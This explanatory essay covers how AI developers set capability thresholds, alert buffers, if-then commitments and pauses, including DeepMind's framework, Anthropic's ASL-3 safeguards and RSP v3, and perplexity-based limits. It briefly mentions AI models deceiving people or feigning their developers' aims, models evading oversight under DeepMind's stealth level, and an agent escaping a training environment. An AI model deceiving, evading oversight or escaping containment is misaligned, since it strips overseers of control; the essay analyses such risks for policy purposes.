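Anthropic explained its 2024 changes by saying that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and over improving their methods. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science was not mature enough to show how large a buffer should be. That is a good reason to doubt that six was the right multiple. But if a late alert is much worse than an early one, the cost rule described earlier calls for a larger buffer when uncertainty is greater.

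Anthropic partly addressed this objection in the 2025 version of its policy by requiring itself to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving it. If it could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This rule works like a buffer that grows as the evidence gets weaker, although Anthropic still judges whether its own evidence is good enough.

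The three-to-six-month schedule in the 2026 policy applies to published reports and does not set how often models are tested. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would rise by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between reports. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

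### Google DeepMind's procedure

Google DeepMind kept the idea of a buffer but tied it to the next assessment instead of a fixed amount of compute. Under version 3.1 of its framework, it first works out how a model could contribute to severe harm. It then sets a capability threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level (CCL), at the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. The framework has CCLs for hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, plus one each for speeding up and automating AI research.

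DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may make exceptions for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. When staff finish further training on a later version, they compare it with the last fully assessed version, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter versions of the dangerous capability evaluations. They repeat the full assessment if the later version's gains could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

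The full assessment centres on early warning evaluations, which test specific threats and estimate how close a model is to each CCL. Evaluators try to give the model the tools and computing power that people are likely to use with it. They compare the evidence with an alert threshold, which may combine test results with expert judgement and other information. The threshold is meant to flag a model that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, DeepMind may test more often or adjust the threshold.

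When a model reaches the alert threshold, DeepMind examines more closely how near it is to the CCL and what risk it poses, with outside experts if needed. It then writes a response plan. Most plans will include safeguards, such as better protection for the model's weights, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring its use. If DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may instead be to change the alert threshold.

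This design adapts to the pace of testing better than a fixed sixfold rule, but it does not explicitly allow for mitigation time. The framework's glossary places alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than CCLs. If full assessments were three months apart and safeguards took six months to build, an alert that covered only the time until the next assessment would give half the time needed. DeepMind says it will not release a model that has reached a CCL until it has judged the remaining risk acceptable, so it could still delay the release, but a delay would not protect the weights from theft.

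### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes them, in a passage added in April 2026, as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. A model that reaches a TCL is already somewhat dangerous, whereas one that trips an alert threshold may not be dangerous at all.

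Google DeepMind has defined two TCLs so far. The first covers models that help people with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on a less than severe scale. The second, called Stealth and Situational Awareness, covers models that understand their surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. For both, DeepMind assesses the remaining risk and applies proportionate safeguards. It only requires a full safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a CCL.

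TCLs can add lead time for severe harm as a side effect. If a model reaches the first weapons level, DeepMind will have to build and test some of the safeguards that a more dangerous model would need. The time this adds depends on how far apart the two levels are, which is unclear. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new levels but notes that the framework never explains how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. The commentary also calls the definition of the stealth level vague.

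That definition also depends on the quality of the evidence. A model with unchanged abilities could reach the stealth level if evaluators lost confidence in a test that had ruled the danger out. DeepMind would then respond earlier than the model's abilities alone required, which is cautious but could cause false alarms. The framework defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so there is less warning before a TCL, although evaluators estimate how close models are to both.

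### Raising the threshold after an alert

DeepMind's procedure allows changing the threshold after an alert, which would normally mean raising it. There is a good case for raising a threshold that was too low, because every later model of similar or greater ability would also trigger it, and it would no longer help distinguish models that are close to danger from those that are not.

An alert threshold is set below the dangerous level, so a correct alert will usually concern a model that is still harmless. Finding that the model is harmless therefore does not show that the threshold was too low. If it did, the developer would raise the threshold after nearly every correct alert. To justify raising it, the review has to find that the dangerous level is further away than the developer had thought, or that its position is less uncertain.

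In the worked example, safeguards were ready in time in 93% of cases with an uncertainty of 4 points and a buffer of 12.

| What the review finds | Change to the threshold | Safeguards ready in time |
|---|---|---|
| Danger probably begins six points higher | Raised by six | 93% |
| Uncertainty is half as large | Raised by three | 93% |
| Nothing new about where danger begins | Raised by six | 50% |

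In the first two cases the developer has corrected an alert that was set too early, but in the third it has given up half its buffer. Small increases can also add up to more than the buffer. If a developer with a sixfold buffer doubled its alert threshold, measured in effective compute, after each of three alerts, the threshold would rise eightfold.

In 2023, Anthropic set a stricter condition, under which it would pause training after an alert unless the next level of security was already in place. It could replace a test as too cautious only if the buffer proved larger than sixfold and the model was not close to being dangerous, and it had to update its published policy before resuming training. DeepMind does not quantify how far from a CCL a model must be, and its framework does not require it to announce changes to alert thresholds. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a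 change reflects new evidence or a reluctance to pay for safeguards.

A developer can also leave the alert where it is and make the response less disruptive. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that the level of autonomy it had chosen a year earlier did not by itself call for stronger safeguards. It turned that threshold into a checkpoint, at which it would test the model further and speed up its preparations. A false alarm at a checkpoint is less disruptive than one that halts training, so a developer can set the checkpoint earlier. The added lead time is useful only if the developer does speed up its preparations when a model reaches the checkpoint.

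## If-then commitments

An early alert is of little use if the developer spends the extra months debating what to do. In an if-then commitment, the developer decides beforehand how it will respond, including by halting if the promised safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, worked through a detailed example in the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper on these commitments. By February 2025, up to 20 companies had promised to publish policies of this kind.

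### The biological weapons example

Karnofsky's example commitment begins with a tripwire, a capability threshold that calls for costly safeguards. A model reaches it once it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person probably has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

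The developer promises to offer such a model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting the dangerous advice, and to store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep a copy of it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when tests showed a model approaching the tripwire.

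The warning tests range from realistic trials to quick quizzes, and Karnofsky suggests an experiment to connect the two. Novices would attempt harmless laboratory tasks, and one group could message a human expert standing in for a future AI model. Researchers would see which steps are hardest and where the expert helps, then turn the novices' exchanges with the expert into quick questions for real models, such as diagnosing a problem from a photograph. The experiment would also test the threat itself, because if novices still failed with an expert on call, a model that only matched the expert would probably not make them dangerous.

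If-then commitments don't suit every risk. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looks for threats that could plausibly cause more than $100 billion of damage, or have a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The safeguards must also be hard to put in place. If they are quick and cheap, the developer should adopt them as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible, which the cost rule also implies. Fraud may be a poor candidate because banks could invest in better detection after the first incidents, before the losses grew too large, so a late alarm would do limited harm.

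### What early preparation buys

In the worked example, safeguards took six months to build. To have them ready in time in 93% of cases, the developer needed a 12-point buffer, and half of its alarms were false. Suppose that the first four months go on inexpensive preparation, such as designing filters and agreeing on tests, and that only the last two involve expensive steps or restrictions on users. The developer can begin preparing at the same point and start the final stage four months later. The safeguards are still ready on the same day, but the final stage begins 8 points below the expected danger level, where only 16% of alarms are false.

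The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of remaining work, with safeguards ready in time in 93% of cases throughout.

| Work left when the costly step begins | Buffer needed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 points | 50% |
| 4 months | 10 points | 31% |
| 2 months | 8 points | 16% |
| 1 month | 7 points | 11% |

The developer can also use better evidence for the later decision, since hard tests are more informative when a model is close to the threshold. If that evidence halves the uncertainty, the buffer for a two-month step falls to 5 points and under 1% of alarms are false. The early preparation is still premature half the time, but the developer loses much less when it is.

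This is why Karnofsky thinks people who disagree about the pace of AI can accept the same commitment. It requires safeguards soon if the danger comes soon, but little more than testing for as long as the danger has not appeared.

The calculation assumes that companies prepare, and there is some evidence from people close to the process that they do. Anthropic said that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting its own standard in time. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director described a similar effect at other companies, saying that managers tend to see security as separate from making products until a commitment makes them realize it could delay their next model (Painter, 2025). METR advises companies on these policies, so Painter is not a neutral source.

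### Safeguards that preparation cannot hurry

Some safeguards take a long time to put in place, however early the developer starts planning. The worked example counts an alarm as false if no crossing follows within 12 months. If a safeguard needs 12 months after the trigger, any alarm early enough to leave that time would therefore count as false. The developer would have to accept a longer forecasting period and a less certain forecast.

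Protection against state hackers is the clearest case. RAND had judged the highest level of security impossible for now, and Painter noted a debate about whether any company could keep a determined state out, or for how long. Small companies struggle even with lower levels of security. Painter had heard that a 30-person company might have to stop its research and move everyone to security work.

Other safeguards depend on unsolved research problems. In 2024 Karnofsky put reliable refusal of dangerous requests in this group, along with assurance that a model will not seek power against its developers' wishes. A company can hire researchers early, but it cannot predict when they will succeed, so its commitment amounts to a promise to pause for an unknown length of time. That is much harder to keep than a promise to spend two months installing filters.

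Early work on such safeguards is still unlikely to be wasted. The Carnegie Endowment paper points out that many threats call for the same protections, especially secure model weights, so preparing for one tripwire helps with others, perhaps including some that nobody has thought of.

Even an ordinary safeguard may take longer than planned. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares plans to halt near a dangerous level to driving towards a cliff and braking close to the edge. A driver who knows exactly where the edge is may still misjudge the brakes. In the worked example, a 12-point buffer is enough in 93% of cases, but this falls to 88% if the six-month estimate for safeguards has a standard deviation of three months.

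### Triggers too vague to fire

A commitment also fails if nobody can tell when its condition has been met. In late 2024, Google's policy referred to a model "significantly enabling" a non-expert to develop a biological threat, and OpenAI's referred to "meaningfully improved assistance". Karnofsky thought such phrases did little harm while models were weak, because a model that failed easy tests was far from the threshold on almost any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, developers need harder ones, and a vague threshold gives them little guidance on how hard to make them.

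Karnofsky's remedy is to pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run within about a year. For the weapons example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Evaluators can build precursor tasks that are easier to run and test the skills the limit eval requires. A model that passes the limit eval may still be harmless in practice, but evaluators would have no practical test left to show this, so the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act.

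A numerical trigger is clearer, but a test still may not show whether it has been met. Karnofsky's example uses a 10% success rate, and the 2025 laboratory trial was too small to show whether novices with AI would complete the trial's core tasks more or less often than that. An absolute success rate is also misleading if novices do equally well without AI. Karnofsky's ideal experiment therefore includes a comparison group, and a well-written trigger would specify both the success rate and the uplift.

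### Who moves the line, and who judges it

Companies write their own tripwires, and they are most tempted to rewrite them when a model is about to reach one. Anthropic, for example, has revised its policy several times as its models have improved. Karnofsky expected frequent changes because many tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning.

Publishing capability thresholds in advance can make it easier to spot when a company changes them for its own convenience. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that are behind the leaders, has the company publish two sets of scores. A model that scores below the first set almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability. The second set is the company's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. A committee must approve any change to the policy at least two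 weeks before it takes effect, and the company keeps a public record of changes. Outsiders could then see that a threshold had changed, though they might still lack the evidence to judge whether the change was justified.

Competition also puts pressure on commitments, because a developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore allows an escape clause, under which a company may stop complying if someone who does not follow the rules is close to building a more capable model. Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own lines because others were doing so. Painter also thought a company that does this should tell its staff, the public and the government that it is no longer managing the risk adequately, and call for the state to intervene. This disclosure might lead to regulation, but it would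 not restore the lead time, and the clause is most likely to apply in a tight race.

Another objection is that developers judge their own results. Painter warned that company reports can slip from testing a model's limits into merely exploring what it can do. To support a claim that a model lacks a capability, evaluators should give it harder and harder tasks until it fails. If no qualified outsider reads the report, evaluators may stop too soon without anyone noticing.

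Karnofsky replies that voluntary commitments are a prototype for regulation, which should eventually be stricter than anything companies would choose for themselves. Under METR's template, one outside organisation helps decide which capabilities the tests have ruled out, and another audits the company each year to check whether it has kept its promises. If the company cannot confirm within four weeks of starting its tests that security matches the model's capabilities, it must halt frontier development.

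Westover doubts that auditors would solve the problem. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let work continue, and might approve dangerous models. This objection applies mainly after a model has crossed its tripwire, when the developer can no longer argue that it lacks the capability. An auditor can still usefully check whether the developer properly tried to find the capability.

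### Commitments nobody made

Some critics argue that models have already crossed the tripwires a careful person might have set in 2020. Such a person might have promised to pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims, and models have since done such things, or come close. The critics say companies should act as though they had made that promise, and stop until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have fully installed them. In their view, developers should act when a system looks potentially dangerous, whether or not it has definitely crossed the line.

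The argument is a useful check on a company that makes a new excuse each time its models cross a line. But people who imagine promises from 2020 already know what models later did, so they can choose lines that models have crossed and overlook the ones they haven't. A commitment that was written down at the time is a fairer example. One is the autonomy threshold that Anthropic turned into a checkpoint about a year after setting it.

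Many of the imagined tripwires would also fail Karnofsky's criteria. A model may behave deceptively in an experiment while being too weak to cause much damage, so a pause at that point could be a costly false alarm. The promise includes no safeguard that would end the pause. Its supporters can answer that developers most need to stop when nobody knows what the right safeguard is. The underlying disagreement is about how much worse a late response would be than an early one.

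### Rules that require looking ahead

Most commitments depend on what a tested model can do now. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also covers future models. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter define tiers of risk, based largely on what models can do, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

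Companies may forecast a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other developers. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A probability distribution is more useful for planning safeguards because, unlike a range of dates or a survey's median date, it shows the chance that a model will cross the threshold in the next few months.

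The code connects these estimates only loosely to action. A company must have a tier's safeguards in place once a model reaches that tier, and must also act if it can foresee that a model's risk will soon become unacceptable. But it does not have to start building safeguards by a date based on its own forecast. A regulator could close this gap by also asking for the mitigation time and comparing it with the forecast.

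METR's template makes forecasts part of the trigger. It starts with ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, with limits set below the best scores of early 2024. A model that reaches any of these limits must go through more intensive tests for specific dangers. Before then, the company uses scaling laws to estimate how much more computation a model would need to pass the limits. It shares its forecasts with its chief executive and staff, and consults an outside auditor every three to six months.

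Once the stricter rules apply, the company must write a "pre-scaleup safety case" and have an outside reviewer approve it before training its leading model further. The safety case must show that the next round of training will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the matching safeguards. The company therefore has to stop when it cannot predict the result, even if no test has detected danger. This should gain lead time, but scaling laws predict general performance much better than individual abilities, so a reviewer who refused to accept guesses would often have to block harmless training runs.

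### Perplexity as a general trigger

Two proposals from OpenAI in November 2026 would replace the specific danger in the trigger with a measure of general ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over *N* tokens is

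loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check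 compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity is useful as an early trigger because it follows a scaling law, which lets a company predict its next model's score before training begins, and because evaluators can calculate it directly, without elicitation. But a company that knows exactly when it will reach a limit may still not know whether that limit is set at the right level. In the terms of the worked example, the speed *g* would be well known and the uncertainty *s* very large.

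Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for good results. Developers measure loss before that stage, so a model could improve greatly afterwards while its official score stayed the same.

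A developer could also keep its score on the permitted side without giving up much ability. For instance, if the shared measure used a particular kind of text, the developer could train on less of it. Developers would then have a reason to do badly on the measure, whereas the usual worry about benchmarks is that developers will inflate their scores.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52% as fast at fixed perplexity as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a 6-point buffer that normally lasted six months would last about eleven and a half. The true gain in time might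 well be smaller, because companies that could no longer lower perplexity would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

Perplexity may therefore work better as a trigger for closer testing than as a limit on its own. Pachocki's proposal allows for this, since Kaplan describes it as combining loss with other measurements.

### Buying time without a trigger

A developer can also slow down without waiting for a test result. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the main purposes are better security for the model's weights and better alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,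 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident prompted the decision and that Amodei was willing to extend the delay.

An incident, rather than a test score, triggered OpenAI's pause two months earlier. According to Constantin, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. Painter had suggested in 2025 that commitments might have to rely on incident reports as tests became less informative. An incident is strong evidence that something can go wrong, but it can happen very late.

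Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model implies the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and pretraining is only one source of progress.

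Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay superintelligence. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable, with a cap of 15%.

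| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | Rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress | About a year |

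These estimates are not independent, because the AI Futures Project produced most of them and Gould and Bostock used its model. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that companies follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic's pretraining delay is a single event.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. No one can steal a model's weights before the model exists, so the security team gains the full six weeks to prepare to protect it. Governments and other companies preparing for dangerous AI in general gain only a few days.

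In the worked example, a developer with a 6-point buffer has its safeguards ready in time in 50% of cases. A three-day delay raises that to 51%, and a two-month delay raises it to 69%. The two-month delay also increases the share of false alarms from 7% to 16%, because more crossings fall outside the 12-month period. A developer that slows down after a sound warning can therefore make the warning look premature.

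## What developers did when tests no longer ruled danger out

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had models that did too well on biology or hacking tests for the company to call them harmless, but no test had shown that any of these models was dangerous. Each company had to decide how to apply its commitments without proof either way.

### Three responses in 2025

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 it released every model under level 2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. Level 3, or ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below that threshold to be released under level 2, but it scored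 better than earlier models on proxy tests for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company then decided to give its next leading model level 3 safeguards, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and expected to have to refine the safeguards once they were in use.

Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tests. Some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards in May 2025 and continued testing.

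The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to resist universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. It worried less about the model revealing single facts, because experts had advised that an attacker would need help over many exchanges. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also describes more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. Since the weights are very large, a thief would have to copy them slowly or risk setting off an alarm.

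Anthropic said in October 2024 that its teams were already developing these safeguards, seven months before they came into use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out only three months before Opus 4, so if Anthropic had waited for the rise in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores before starting, it would probably have had to delay Opus 4 or release it with weaker protection.

Anthropic also narrowed the security standard about a week before it took effect. Until 14 May 2025, the standard covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change minor. Critics faulted the company's conduct at the time, including in an article about the release of Opus 4 titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The revision made the promised response easier to deliver without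 changing the capability threshold, so outsiders who watch only the threshold would miss a change like this.

Later evidence did not settle whether Opus 4 had needed ASL-3. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit for novices, but by June 2026 Anthropic was willing to say that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed a slightly reworded version of the threshold. Anthropic also released that model as Claude Fable 5, a version for general use that blocks high-risk work in biology and hacking. If no earlier model had crossed the threshold, the alarm came about a year early. It would then narrowly count as false by the 12-month standard in the worked example, but the safeguards would have been ready in time.

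OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It had said in June that it expected its coming models to reach the High level in biology. It treated ChatGPT agent as High, although it wrote in the safety report that it had no definitive evidence the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI added a fast filter to pick out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model to judge whether the answers were dangerous. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August, and in February 2026 it applied the same reasoning to hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex.

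Google DeepMind's rules allowed a smaller response, because it sets its alert thresholds below the Critical Capability Level, the point at which it considers a capability dangerous. In the spring of 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for hacking and that a later version might reach the Critical Capability Level within a few months. Google sped up its work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google said the model needed further evaluation.

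Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, did not reach any Critical Capability Level. The hacking alert was therefore early when judged against Google's estimate of a few months, though Google had given that estimate as a possibility, not a firm forecast. The early alert did Google little harm, since it had sped up preparation without restricting a product.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed the results of two and a half years of its if-then commitments. It had hoped the commitments would force it to build safeguards and encourage competitors to adopt similar rules, and it reported success on both. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. That had mostly not happened, because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed one.

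In this zone of ambiguity, the quick biology tests no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. Slower studies had not settled the question, because the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results and newer models were available by the time it ended.

A bigger trial might have narrowed the uncertainty about mid-2025 models, but it would have taken at least as long. Slow studies are better at confirming danger in current models than at ruling it out. A strongly positive result for an old model remains useful because a newer model is unlikely to be less helpful, but a negative result does not rule out danger in a better one.

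Ambiguous evidence was enough for Anthropic's own decisions. A company that thinks responding late is much worse than responding early can reasonably add safeguards when danger is only plausible, as all three did in 2025. But a lack of proof that models are safe is less likely to persuade a legislature to restrict a whole industry. Anthropic acknowledged that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for everyone to act.

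Anthropic had run into the same problem with its threshold for automated AI research. It wrote on 10 February that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. If a model crossed the threshold, the company had to explain what risks might arise from the model pursuing goals of its own and how it had reduced them. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, because it had promised one for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That promise meant it no longer had to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold before preparing a report.

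### Separate promises for the company and the industry

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought every leading developer should do.

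Anthropic gave three reasons. The zone of ambiguity weakened the public case for action, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic also argued in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

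| A model could | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams would not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Significantly help expert-backed teams make new and far more destructive weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security good enough to stop most state hackers |
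| Fit two years of AI progress into one | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, tests of alignment, and outside review | The same argument for state-backed teams, company insiders and the model itself |

In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation on its own. It makes no such forecast for the second row, and for the third it says it cannot guarantee safety unilaterally. The split therefore matters most for models more capable than those of 2025. Anthropic also promised to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

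For its other safety work, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of goals and grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says in its policy that it will try not to weaken them merely because it is failing to meet them. In regular Risk Reports, it explains how its models' capabilities, the threats they pose and the safeguards on them relate to one another.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from AI companies were worthless, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an October exchange between Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that version 3.0 of the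 policy abandoned the promise to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. He also criticised Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework for containing no binding rules on the company's internal use of its models.

Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He listed safety measures that had cost the company money in the past year, including strict biology filters, a delay to Mythos and support for regulation in California. He also argued that a company has far more influence over its competitors' safety practices if its own models are among the best.

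Those measures are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. But Calvin's point about the promise still stands, because a government or competitor needs to know in advance what the company will do. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it delayed a training run although no test had required it to. The same discretion also leaves it free not to pause.

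The zone of ambiguity also gives only limited support for the change. It explains why Anthropic could not persuade others to act, but if the company cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, the cost rule described earlier calls for a larger buffer rather than a weaker promise. The case for promising less depends mainly on the other two reasons, especially on whether a pause by one company would make the world less safe.

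### Measuring the cost of false alarms

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, its classifiers had two measurable drawbacks. They needed extra computation, which Anthropic described only as moderate, and they blocked some harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues had measured both effects for a prototype in the research paper behind the classifiers, published earlier in 2025. Running the model with the prototype took 23.7% more computation than running it alone, and the share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic said it had significantly reduced mistaken blocks before releasing Opus 4. Even if Opus 4 did not need the classifiers, most users would hardly have noticed them.

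Fable 5's safeguards restricted harmless use much more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that at launch, almost all biology queries were sent to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model that often gave worse answers. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier to recognise more harmless questions, such as those about symptoms or laboratory results. In its tests, this cut the number of biology queries sent to Opus 5 by about 85%, so Anthropic had come to think that Fable 5 could safely answer most of the queries the launch version would have diverted.

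These blocked queries do not make the warning about Fable 5 a false alarm as defined here, because Anthropic's assessments found that the model could give a malicious user significant help. They do indicate how much legitimate work would be blocked if a company responded to a false alarm in the same way. Biologists were affected most. Even after the August update, Fable 5 did not answer questions in virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it was not yet usable for professional research or drug development. Anthropic pointed out that legitimate work can closely resemble weapons work. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

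Anthropic chose the broad filter because waiting for a more precise one would have kept Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months. The company instead released the model to everyone except people with biology questions, and took at least six weeks to refine the filter. A crude filter burdens users while it is in place, but it is quick to build, so a developer that receives a late warning can use one to shorten its mitigation time. The harm from being early therefore varies from month to month, unlike in the worked example. It may be high at first and fall as the filter improves.

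Some drawbacks of a false alarm persist because companies rarely announce that the alarm was false. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it found that Opus 4 did not need them. It has since kept improving them, and in its 2026 policy it promises to maintain or strengthen them. That is sensible now that newer models seem to need such protections, but it means Anthropic never had to announce whether the original alarm was right. Nobody appears to have measured how much these precautions hurt or helped the company's credibility.

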